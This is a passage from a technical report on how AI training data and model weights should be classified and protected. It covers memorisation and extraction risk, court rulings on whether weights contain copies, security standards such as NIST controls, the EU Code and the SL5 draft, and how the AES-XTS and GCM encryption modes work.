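Differential privacy is the only one of these methods that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single record can influence the trained model. In the standard definition, a training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set T of possible models,

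Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ.

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, adding a patient's note can make any outcome at most e (about 2.7) times as likely, so someone who studies the weights learns little about whether the note was in the training data. Developers usually provide this guarantee by capping each record's effect on an update and adding random noise, which tends to make the model less accurate. The guarantee also weakens quickly for groups of records. For a patient with 40 notes, the factor becomes e⁴⁰, which offers no protection unless the developer treats all 40 notes as one record. Kapelinski and Kreutz cite a 2023 study by Lukas and colleagues in which fine-tuned models still leaked some personal data after scrubbing or differentially private training.

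A developer can test how much the weights reveal by planting invented records in the training data, trying to extract them, and comparing the results with invented records that the model has never seen. The test should use the weights directly, since a thief would, and it can justify a lower label only for the attacks that the developer tried. Until such a test has been done, it seems safest to give the weights the label of the most sensitive data used to train them.

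### Two courts on whether weights contain copies

In November 2025, a German court and an English court reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights can be a copy of its training data.

The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November in a case that GEMA, which manages music rights, had brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025), the court held that memorising the lyrics in the model and outputting them to a user are each acts of reproduction under copyright law. The court applied Germany's exception for text and data mining only to the copying involved in preparing training material. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* adds that the court was convinced the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in two versions of the model. The court ordered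 OpenAI not to reproduce the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany.

A week earlier, the English High Court had rejected most of a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The main remaining question was whether the weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported or distributed. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, the court accepted that an intangible item such as a weight file can qualify as an "article" under the relevant law. But the weights also had to be a copy, and *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) reports that, on the evidence, they had never contained or stored Getty's pictures.

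The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Munich court found that the lyrics were in the model, whereas Getty never tried to prove that the weights included its photographs. According to Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025), Getty argued that it didn't need to, because making the weights in the UK would have infringed copyright. The English judgment therefore doesn't settle what would happen to a model that demonstrably contains a work, as Llama 3.1 70B does with *Harry Potter*.

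Neither ruling is final. Hogan Lovells lists the Munich case as pending at the Higher Regional Court, and its *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the English one as under appeal. The English judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). If Getty wins, who is liable could depend on where the weights are stored. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brings the weights into the UK, while the web version runs on servers abroad and would presumably not infringe.

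Two US courts have held that training can be fair use, with limitations. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model that has memorised a work may still be an infringing copy of it, and that a court could then order the model destroyed.

None of this determines which confidentiality label the weights should carry. Song lyrics are public, so a file that contains them needs no extra secrecy, although its owner may have to delete it. Whether weights contain training data affects their handling more directly when the data is personal. Kapelinski and Kreutz point out that a model that reproduces someone's data on demand raises questions under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people rights to access their data and have it erased. A developer who labels weights "not personal data" is claiming that an attacker could not extract personal data from them.

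### Models trained on classified material

A wrong label can do more harm when the data are military secrets. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reported that the US defence department was planning to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on classified military data. At the time, models could only read such data.

Processing a document doesn't change a model's weights. When a model summarises a secret report for an analyst, the report passes through the KV cache and perhaps a log, and both need the report's label. The Associated Press's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) concerns agreements to use models on classified systems, and such use doesn't in itself require training on secrets. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* describes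 training as a new development with its own security risks, because it would put surveillance reports and similar intelligence into the models.

Under the reported plans, the training would take place in accredited data centres, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would need a security clearance for access. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* says the training would produce separate versions of the models for military use. These arrangements fit the view that weights inherit the label of their data, since models trained on classified data would be kept apart from those that companies sell to the public.

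The department's 2025 guide to AI cybersecurity risk instead advises system owners to review outputs for new types of data. That review alone would come too late for a model trained on secrets, because the weights could contain a secret for months before it appeared in an answer. Labeling the weights file as soon as training ends gives it the right protection from the start.

A classification label alone doesn't enforce need-to-know. Suppose a model is trained on reports about two secret programmes, and an analyst cleared for only one of them asks it questions. A storage system can block access to reports about the other programme, but the model's weights don't store each programme's information in a separate file that can be restricted. The owner would have to limit the model to people cleared for both programmes or train a separate model for each.

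### When public data produces secret weights

The label inherited from the training data can only set a minimum for the weights. Unreleased weights can need the highest rating even if the developer trained them only on a public web crawl, because the model can do things that no single page of the crawl would enable. A model trained on ten thousand public chemistry papers may be able to answer a question that none of them answers, which makes it a more extreme case of sensitivity by compilation.

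Labeling a weight file requires separate assessments of what training data an attacker could recover from it and what someone could do with the model. The file takes the higher of the two resulting levels. Recoverable training data will usually set the level for a small model that a clinic has fine-tuned on its patients' notes, while the model's capabilities will usually set it for a leading laboratory's unreleased model.

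This matters most when a developer wants to publish the weights. Publishing may make sense if the model's abilities are modest or rivals already have them, but neither reason protects the patients whose records are in the training data. A developer who assessed only the model's abilities would also release any patient data that can be recovered from the weights.

### Adapters, quantized copies and distilled models

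Developers usually add to a trained model, compress it or use it to train other models, and each resulting file needs a label.

If the developer trains an adapter on the patient notes, anything the training retains from them is stored in the adapter. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged. For a table of weights with d rows and k columns, it trains two narrow tables with a total of r × (d + k) numbers, where the rank r is small. With 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, it trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The base model can therefore keep its old label, and only the adapter needs the label of the notes. If the developer merges the two into one file, that file takes the higher of the two labels.

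Adapters seem to memorise less of their training data than fully fine-tuned models do. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned models on scientific papers, generated 1,000 texts from each and searched them for plagiarism. When every training sample appeared 20 times, full fine-tuning produced paraphrased copies in more than half of the texts, while LoRA produced almost none. But the models wrote freely in this test, and someone who prompted one with the beginning of a patient's note might extract more. Savine (2025), in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, used reports of drug side effects and found that a higher rank increases memorisation. Using an adapter is therefore not a sufficient reason to give the weights a lower label.

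Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, often four instead of 16. The rounding destroys some memorised text, but how much depends on the method. Kapelinski and Kreutz fine-tuned a model with one billion parameters on business emails, including invented ones with random account numbers, and then quantized it with three methods. The model reproduced none of the invented records after quantization with either of the two methods that adjust their rounding to a sample of text. With the third method, which uses only the weights, it reproduced 5.3% of them.

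In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) got a much less reassuring result with text from pretraining. A four-bit version of another one-billion-parameter model reproduced 72% of the passages that the original had memorised, and lost only about 4% of its general ability. The smallest of the three models tested kept 39% and the middle one 27%. Sasi concludes that larger models retain more, but three models are weak evidence for a trend, especially when the middle one retained least. However much it has retained, a quantized copy should keep the original's label, because it can do nearly everything the original can and, at a quarter of the size, is easier to steal.

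Distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), is harder to judge. The student may never see the original data but can still memorise some of it. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025), students that had not seen the original data directly still reproduced more of it than models of the same size that had trained on it, by 3.4% for exact matches and 57% for a measure of extraction.

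Other studies found that student models inherit much less of what their teachers memorised. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the teacher had memorised 1,955 examples that a similar model to the student, trained ordinarily, had not. The student memorised 18 of them. *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports a large reduction in memorisation for image generators.

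Whether a student model inherits memorised data may depend on what it receives from the teacher. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) shows, with synthetic data, that a student can learn a teacher's memorised examples without seeing them if it receives the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer. Because results are mixed, a distilled model should start with the label of the teacher's training data. Unlike a quantized copy, it is a good candidate for a lower label after testing, since it is often less capable and may have retained very little of that data.

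### A record deleted from the corpus

Suppose a patient asks the hospital to delete her notes. The developer removes them from the corpus and destroys the keys to every encrypted copy, which makes those copies unreadable. The model trained on the notes doesn't change, so if it could reproduce her diagnosis before, it still can.

Further training on other data does not reliably remove what a model has memorised. Li and colleagues tested a medical model before and after it was fine-tuned for a new task. The share of responses that repeated at least 50 tokens of its earlier training text fell only from 8.85% to 7.90%, and most of the repeated passages were the same in both tests.

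The sure way to remove notes from a model is to retrain it without them. For a large model, that could mean repeating most of an expensive run, unless the developer still has a checkpoint from before training reached those notes. An adapter is much cheaper to replace, which is a good reason to keep private data in one. The developer deletes the adapter and trains a new one on the remaining notes, without changing the base model.

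Instead of retraining the model, machine unlearning adjusts the existing weights until the model no longer reproduces the record. The adjustments are often very small, and quantization can undo them. In a four-bit format, each weight in a block must take one of 16 values. If unlearning has moved a weight by less than the gap between two of those values, rounding can give it the same value the original weight would have received. Kapelinski and Kreutz cite several studies in which four-bit quantization restored content that a model had supposedly unlearned. A developer who uses unlearning to remove a record should therefore test the quantized version that users will run.

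Every checkpoint, quantized copy and distilled model made before the deletion may also retain information from the notes. To find these files, the developer needs a record of which version of the corpus each one came from, and that record belongs with the label.

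## What standards, laws and developers' own policies require

A classification label protects data only if a rule requires some protection for data with that label. The rules for stored AI data differ in how strict they are, whom they bind and who checks compliance. A stricter rule isn't necessarily more binding, since the strictest document so far is a draft that nobody has to follow.

### The developers' shared advice

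Some of the mildest demands come from the developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, drew on its member firms' publications for its *Issue Brief* on basic security practices. The Forum recommends encrypting weights wherever they are stored, including in backups, with a strong standard such as AES-256. It also recommends labelling sensitive data, giving people and programs only the access they need, and requiring two or more administrators to act together on critical tasks.

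The Frontier Model Forum's brief contains no advice on where to store encryption keys, how to clear accelerator memory or how to erase drives. A firm could follow the encryption advice and still keep the key on the same drive as the weights, although that would go against the brief's general principle of layered defences. The brief also doesn't treat training data separately, so a corpus would count only as sensitive data to label. The advice is not binding, but the Forum suggests independent audits even where no law requires them.

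### The 2025 guidance on AI data

*AI Data Security*, guidance that the NSA and its partners published in May 2025, focuses on data. It is meant for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't provide for inspections.

NSA recommends storing AI data on devices whose encryption modules comply with FIPS 140-3, a US standard for the hardware and software that encrypts data. The standard has several levels of strictness, and each organisation chooses one based on its own risk assessment. NSA also recommends erasing a working drive that held AI data before reusing or retiring it, either by destroying the encryption key, using the drive's block-erase function or overwriting the data. It refers readers to NIST's SP 800-88 for choosing between these methods.

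Much of the advice concerns tampering. The developer should calculate each dataset's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Whoever supplies the original should sign it digitally, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. If an attacker altered the patient notes from the earlier example, the hash would no longer match, and the attacker couldn't produce a valid signature without a signer's key.

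NSA also advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification level as its input. If a doctor asks a model to summarise a "moderate, medical" note, the summary is "moderate, medical" too, even if it omits the sensitive parts. This is cautious, but it means the hospital doesn't have to judge how sensitive each answer is.

### Three controls from NIST's catalogue

After rating a system under FIPS 199, US federal agencies must select its security controls from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53. They assess whether the controls work and authorise each system before it operates. NIST wrote the catalogue to carry out its duties under a federal information security law, and private companies may use it voluntarily. Three of the controls, SC-28, SC-4 and MP-6, cover stored and leftover data.

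SC-28 is a control for protecting information at rest. In the text that CSF Tools reproduces, the organisation fills in which information to protect and whether to protect its confidentiality, integrity or both. A company that adopted SC-28 voluntarily could list its payroll records but not its model weights and still report that it had implemented the control.

SC-28 and its first enhancement, which requires encryption, are in the starting set of controls for moderate- and high-impact systems, but not for low-impact ones. According to the NIST discussion in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, the strength of the encryption should match the information's category or classification, so information with a higher label may need stronger encryption. Two further enhancements, moving information to offline storage and keeping keys in protected storage, aren't in any starting set. They apply only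 if an agency chooses to add them, even for a high-impact system.

SC-4 requires that nobody who receives a shared resource after its release can read what an earlier user or program left there. The control doesn't prescribe a method, so a cloud operator could overwrite the memory or block access to it until new data has replaced the old. According to the discussion in *SC-4 Information in Shared System Resources*, the control does not cover remanence, the traces left by nominally deleted data.

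MP-6 requires an organisation to sanitize storage media, such as drives, before disposing of them, releasing them from its control or reusing them. The strength of the sanitization method must match the information's category.

Suppose an agency's hospital trains a model on patient notes on a rented server. SC-28 applies while the notes are stored on the drive between training runs. When the run ends and the accelerator goes to another tenant, SC-4 applies to anything left in its memory. MP-6 applies when the operator removes the drive. If the hospital deletes the file but keeps using the drive, traces of the notes may remain. SC-4 excludes such traces, and MP-6 applies only when the drive is about to leave or change use. Until then, the main protection is the encryption that SC-28 calls for.

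*Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) sets out similar requirements that NIST recommends for private companies holding government information. An agency can make these requirements binding by writing them into a contract.

### NIST's unfinished overlays for AI

The catalogue treats a weight file like any other file. NIST is therefore preparing Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). An overlay is a set of additions and choices that adapts the catalogue to a particular use. In a January outline, NIST (2026) planned an introductory volume and four overlays, one each for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. It aimed to publish drafts of the introduction and the first overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if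 it had the resources.

The overlay for developers is planned to follow those on predictive and generative AI. The first overlay covers organisations that use a model to predict when machines will need maintenance or to screen job applicants. Its proposed controls include SC-28 and a control against exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, but not SC-4 or MP-6.

These two controls still apply even though the overlay leaves them out, because NIST assumes that an organisation has already implemented the controls for moderate-impact systems, which include both. But they would come without AI-specific advice, such as what counts as clearing an accelerator between two tenants. The assumption of moderate impact may also be too low for a laboratory's unreleased weights, whose theft could cause a high-impact loss. NIST has said it will revisit that assumption.

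### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Thirteen independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025). Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may demonstrate compliance in another way, and gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce the duties, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

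Appendix 4.2 of the Code, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains six measures for unreleased model parameters, which are the weights:

1. The developer keeps a secure internal registry of every device and location where the weights are stored.
2. It controls access on all those devices, with alerts if someone copies weights to a device that it doesn't manage.
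3. It encrypts the weights in transit and at rest with at least 256-bit security, and stores the keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that guards keys.
4. It decrypts the weights only for legitimate use, and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off.
5. It uses confidential computing "as appropriate", in hardware that can prove what software it runs.
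6. It lets only the staff who need access into data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and inspects those sites regularly.

The registry may be the hardest of these to maintain, because training and serving a model leave copies on many machines. The developer has to know about each copy to protect or erase it.

The third measure requires that weights are "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate", and a developer could cite "as appropriate" to justify an exception. The fourth measure has no such qualification. It rules out leaving decrypted weights on a server's local drive to save loading time, but it allows a decrypted copy in main memory and sets no limit on how long the copy may stay there. Weights that stay in the page cache after a program has ended would meet the requirement about the type of memory, though it is harder to argue that they are still in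 "legitimate use".

All six measures concern weights. Two pages later in the Code, developers agree to check training data for signs of tampering as a precaution against sabotage, which is the closest the Code comes to a rule on training data. The measures in Appendix 4.2 stop applying to a model once its developer publishes the weights, and they don't cover a small company that fine-tunes a modest model on patient notes. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

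Signatories report their measures to the European AI Office. They also agree to test their own defences, but commit to independent external security reviews only if their internal expertise is inadequate. Under the Code, signatories initially judge for themselves whether that expertise is adequate.

### RAND's five security levels

The EU measures are the same whoever the attacker is. RAND instead starts with the attacker and asks what a developer would need to stop them. Each of its levels describes defences that would probably stop most attacks of one kind:

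- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state institutions.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in the attacker's effort, since the same intelligence service may attack one laboratory routinely and devote years to another. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and skills well ahead of anything publicly known.

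RAND recommends measures for each level, including keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and using confidential computing. The levels are voluntary and RAND doesn't certify laboratories, so the reliability of a claim to have reached SL3 depends on who assessed it.

### What the SL5 Standard adds

The SL5 Standard, a first draft from March 2026, turns the highest of these levels into specific requirements. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on NIST's catalogue and focused on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

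The standard puts the weights of a laboratory's most capable models into Weight Enclaves, isolated parts of a network that itself has no outside connections. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only software that the laboratory has tested and signed. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside it. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights run elsewhere on the network.

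A hardware limit on outbound data then makes theft slow, even if every other defence has failed. The draft does not set the limit, but the arithmetic is simple: the time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the permitted rate. For the 2 TB weight file of a trillion-parameter model to take a year, the limit would have to be

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second.

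But a four-bit copy of the model takes up only 0.5 TB and would get out in three months at that rate, so the laboratory has to base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing.

The limit also restricts legitimate work. At about four bytes of text per token, 63,000 bytes per second is roughly 16,000 tokens per second, the output of 320 copies of a model each producing 50 tokens per second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. A full 14 TB checkpoint would take seven years to transfer, so staff would have to carry it between enclaves on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this could make training across several sites infeasible.

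Another requirement is that decrypted weights stay out of the server's main memory, where an administrator could read them. The EU Code allows them there. In the SL5 design, the sender checks the accelerator's attestation, a signed report on what the accelerator is and what software it runs, before sending the weights. The weights arrive at the accelerator still encrypted, and it decrypts them only after blocking the host's access to the relevant part of the accelerator's memory. It encrypts the data again before the host regains access.

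Current commercial chips fall short of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still depends on a protected environment in the server's main processor, and the commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Current implementations also can't prevent an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data.

The draft adapts the NIST enhancement on key storage, requiring each accelerator in an enclave to keep its keys in a secure element that the host can't read. It adds nothing to SC-4 or MP-6, so it gives laboratories no new instructions for clearing an accelerator or retiring a drive. The original controls remain necessary because the draft supplements existing high-security standards.

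The draft requires the laboratory to hold all outside training data in a separate staging area until software has screened it for content meant to corrupt a model, and people must review what the software flags. The draft states that even the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

The draft's acknowledgements list senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. Thiergart and colleagues note that this doesn't imply endorsement of everything in the draft. It also doesn't commit any of the three companies to following it. A laboratory that adopted the draft would certify its own facilities, through its chief security officer or a site manager. The draft's open questions include whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

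### Demands on weights and on corpora

| Document | Whom it binds | Stored weights | Training corpora | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum brief | Nobody | Encrypt all copies, including backups | Label if sensitive | Auditors, if a firm hires them |
| *AI Data Security* | Nobody | General data practices | Classify, encrypt, sign, erase drives before reuse | Nobody outside the organisation |
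| SP 800-53 | US federal agencies | Depends on the system's rating | Depends on the system's rating | The agency |
| EU Code, Appendix 4 | Companies that sign | Registry, 256-bit encryption, keys on a TPM, decryption only to non-persistent memory | Check for tampering | The company, with reports to the AI Office |
| SL5 Standard | Nobody | Enclaves, limited outbound data, decryption inside the accelerator | Isolate and screen outside data | The laboratory |

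The two documents written for leading laboratories, the EU Code and the SL5 Standard, focus mainly on keeping weights secret and training data free of tampering. This makes sense for a laboratory that trains on public web pages, which need protection from tampering more than secrecy.

It works less well for a private fine-tuning set, which needs both kinds of protection. Following either document would do little to keep the patient notes secret. The hospital would have to rely on privacy law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation in Europe or HIPAA in the United States, and on general controls such as SC-28. A developer that received the notes and applied only the EU Code's measures for weights could encrypt the fine-tuned model but leave the notes on an unencrypted drive.

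### Whether such rules reward paperwork

CCIA, a technology industry association, called the EU Code "a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to IPWatchdog. A more serious objection is that developers may put their effort into paperwork instead of security. A developer can write a policy, fill in the blanks of SC-28 with the files that are easiest to protect, explain why confidential computing wasn't "appropriate", and pass a review without making its weights any harder to steal.

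The usual argument for a published baseline is that outsiders can audit a company against it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regards the Code's safety and security chapter as a minimum standard that may shape expectations worldwide. If several companies accept the same minimum, an auditor can ask each the same questions and compare the answers.

How easily an auditor can check compliance with a rule depends on its wording. If a rule requires a registry of all copies of model weights, an auditor can search randomly chosen servers for weight files and compare the results with the registry. If 5% of the servers hold an unlisted copy, a sample of 60 will include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If the only unlisted copy is on one engineer's laptop among 1,000 devices, a sample of 60 has only a 6% chance of including it. A rule that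 requires measures "as appropriate" is much harder to audit, because the auditor first has to establish what would have been appropriate.

Cost is a weaker objection when the file is valuable. NIST advises that a security mechanism shouldn't cost more than the damage it could prevent, and that organisations should apply the same reasoning to the cost of evidence that it works. Sampling 60 servers costs very little compared with training a leading model. The full set of EU measures would be excessive for a clinic with one small model, and the Code allows simpler compliance for small companies.

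Some rules also call for tests of the defences. NIST's control on exfiltration, which the SL5 Standard uses as the basis for its limit on outbound data, requires organisations to conduct exfiltration tests. For example, a laboratory could put a worthless file the size of its weights inside an enclave and hire a team to try to get it out.

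## How encryption at rest works and what each layer protects

Most of these rules call for encrypting stored weights, which can happen in several places. The drive can encrypt everything it stores, the operating system can encrypt a whole volume, a cloud service can encrypt each file it receives, or the developer can encrypt the file before sending it anywhere. All four usually use the AES cipher, but the data becomes readable again at different points, so they differ in which of the five readers they stop.

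### How AES works

AES turns a 16-byte block into another 16-byte block. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) defines a block cipher such as AES as a family of permutations, from which the key selects one. Each permutation assigns every possible block its own output block. There are 2¹²⁸ possible blocks, too many to list, but a computer with the key can quickly calculate the output for any of them. It can also reverse the calculation, because no two inputs share an output, while the outputs look random to anyone without the key.

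Under one key, AES always encrypts the same 16-byte block to the same output. If a developer ran AES on each block of a weight file separately, every block of zeros would encrypt to the same 16 bytes, and anyone could see where the zeros were. AES therefore needs a mode of operation, a procedure that makes identical blocks encrypt differently. The two modes that matter most for stored AI data are XTS, which encrypts drives, and GCM, which suits files.

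### XTS: encrypting a drive in place

A drive reads and writes in sectors, typically of 4,096 bytes, or 256 AES blocks. An encrypted sector has to fit exactly where the unencrypted one would go, so there is no room for extra data. XTS makes equal blocks differ by mixing their position into the calculation. According to Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, it encrypts block j of sector N as

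C = AES(K, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where T = AES(K′, N) × αʲ.

P is the original block and C the encrypted one. The sign ⊕ (XOR) compares two blocks bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. XTS uses one key, K′, to turn the sector number into a mask, T. It then multiplies by αʲ, a simple operation on the bits, to give each block in the sector a different mask. It applies the mask before and after encrypting the block with the other key, K.

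XTS uses two keys, which makes product descriptions confusing. Dworkin (2010), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, lists a 256-bit key for XTS with AES-128 and a 512-bit key for XTS with AES-256. A drive with a "256-bit XTS key" may therefore fall short of the 256-bit security specified in the EU Code.

XTS doesn't detect tampering, because it has nowhere to store a check value. If an attacker changes one bit of an encrypted block, the whole block decrypts to 16 bytes of garbage and the drive reports no error. In a file with two bytes per weight, that would corrupt eight weights. The attacker can't choose the new values, but can copy an older version of a sector back into its place, where it will decrypt correctly. NIST still approves XTS because some storage devices have no room for check values.

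Brož and Sedláček explain that the simplest threat model for this kind of encryption is a stolen device, where the attacker sees the encrypted data once. But a cloud operator can copy a customer's encrypted disk every day. Unchanged data in the same place encrypts to the same bytes, so the operator can compare copies to see which blocks the customer has changed, though not what those blocks contain.

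XTS also becomes weaker as one pair of keys protects more data. If two blocks happen to be identical after masking, an attacker who can overwrite one of them may be able to control what the other decrypts to. The probability of such a match is roughly the square of the number of blocks, divided by 2¹²⁸. It is 2⁻⁵⁶ for 1 TiB and 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, for 256 TiB.

A proposed change to the XTS standard would limit the data encrypted with each pair of keys to somewhere between those two amounts. Brož and Sedláček objected that this would make most existing products non-compliant without improving protection when a device is stolen. In September 2026, NIST's *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026) announced a draft that adopts the new version of the standard and clarifies the limits, with comments open until 16 October. A 1 TB weight file is within even the lower limit, but a 500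 TiB volume of training data would need several pairs of keys.

### GCM: encryption with a check for tampering

GCM adds a check value, called a tag, which is usually 16 bytes long. It also needs a nonce, a number that the program uses only once with each key. In the recommended form, GCM works as follows:

1. The program joins a 12-byte nonce to a 4-byte counter.
2. It encrypts this block with AES, increases the counter by one and repeats, which produces a stream of random-looking bytes.
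3. It XORs the stream with the file to get the encrypted file.
4. It computes the tag from the encrypted file and any additional data that should stay readable but unaltered, such as a file name.

When someone opens the file, the program recomputes the tag and releases the contents only if it matches the stored one. An attacker without the key can do slightly better than guessing tags at random, and the advantage grows with message length. By Dworkin's formula, the chance of a successful forgery is only about 2⁻⁹⁶ for the longest possible message with a 16-byte tag.

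GCM fails badly if two files are encrypted with the same key and nonce, because both then get the same stream. Suppose a developer encrypts a published model and a private fine-tuned version of it this way. Anyone can recover the stream by XORing the published model with its encrypted copy, and then use it to decrypt the private version. Repeated nonces can also reveal the secret value behind the tags, which lets an attacker forge tags. Dworkin considers keeping nonces unique almost as important as keeping the key secret.

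A program can count its nonces or pick them at random. *DNDK-GCM* (Gueron, 2026), which proposes a safer variant, notes that many systems pick at random because keeping a counter can be burdensome or error-prone. NIST limits random nonces to 2³² messages per key, which keeps the risk of a repeat negligible. Participants at two NIST workshops called this limit a significant problem, according to NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025). Whether it affects an AI developer depends on message size. With 64 MiB messages, one key could cover 288 petabytes, but a corpus encrypted in separate 4 KiB records would reach the limit at 17.6 TB.

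If a training program saves its nonce counter in the checkpoint, restoring that checkpoint after a crash also restores the old count, and the program encrypts the next files with nonces it has already used. Dworkin requires systems to prevent such repeats after a loss of power, for example by always storing a count that is ahead of the one in use. A simpler solution for checkpoints is to encrypt each one with a new data key.

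NIST is revising the GCM standard. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (June 2026) proposes a version with wider, 32-byte blocks that would allow many more messages per key, but NIST had not yet written a draft at that point.

### Where the plaintext appears

A self-encrypting drive encrypts and decrypts data inside its own controller, so once unlocked it outputs readable data (plaintext). Opal, a common specification for such drives, protects data only after the drive has left its owner's control and lost power. A thief who removes a drive from a server can't read its data, provided the manufacturer implemented the encryption correctly, which some have not. But an intruder who logs in to the running server can read whatever the account has access to.

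With volume encryption programs such as BitLocker or Cryptsetup, the server's operating system decrypts the data. The data is still encrypted on the cable to the drive and first becomes readable in main memory. Some file systems encrypt individual files or folders instead, so different users can have different keys. In both cases, an attacker who controls the running server can usually read whatever it has unlocked.

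An object store is a cloud service that stores named files and sends them over a network. With server-side encryption, the developer uploads a file through an encrypted connection, and the service decrypts the upload, encrypts the file for storage and writes it to a drive. The plaintext therefore appears on the service's machines. The service also decrypts the file for anyone who requests it with valid credentials, including a thief who has stolen the developer's password.

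With client-side encryption, the developer encrypts the file before uploading it, so the service stores only ciphertext. The file stays encrypted until a machine loads the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that during ordinary inference, the weights are readable in that machine's main memory and on its connection to the accelerator. If the machine belongs to a cloud operator, the operator's software or someone with physical access can read them there unless the machine uses confidential computing.

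| Layer | Plaintext first appears | Thief of the drive | Intruder with stolen credentials | Insider | Cloud operator | Next tenant of the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-encrypting drive | At the drive's connector | Stopped if the drive is locked | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped only if the operator clears the drive or changes its key |
| Volume or file system | In the server's main memory | Stopped if the key is elsewhere | Not stopped on the running server | Not stopped on the running server | Not stopped if the operator runs the server | Stopped if the old key is unavailable |
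| Object store, server-side | On the storage service's machines | Stopped | Not stopped if the account can read the file | Not stopped if the account can read the file | Not stopped if the operator can use the key | Stopped |
| Client-side | On the machine that loads the file | Stopped | Stopped unless the credentials also give access to the key | Stopped unless the insider can use the key | Stopped in storage, but not on a rented server that loads the file | Stopped |

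The last column covers only drives, and none of these layers clears an accelerator's memory. Developers can use several layers at once, for example by storing a client-side encrypted file on a self-encrypting drive. Each outer layer then also protects data the inner one doesn't cover, such as temporary files on the same drive.

### Encrypting a 1 TB weight file

A developer who encrypts a 1 TB weight file with GCM before uploading it has to split it into at least 15 messages, because GCM's four-byte counter limits each message to 2³⁹ − 256 bits, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB, or about 68.7 GB. Much smaller messages work better, because a program shouldn't use any part of a message until it has processed the whole message and checked the tag.

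At 64 MiB per chunk, the file has 14,902 chunks, the last one shorter than the rest. The tags add only 238 KB. The developer creates a new data key for the file and numbers the chunks from 0 to 14,901. Dworkin suggests splitting the 12-byte nonce into four bytes that identify the device or context and eight bytes for a counter, so the chunk number can serve as the counter. The developer also includes the total number of chunks in each chunk's additional authenticated data.

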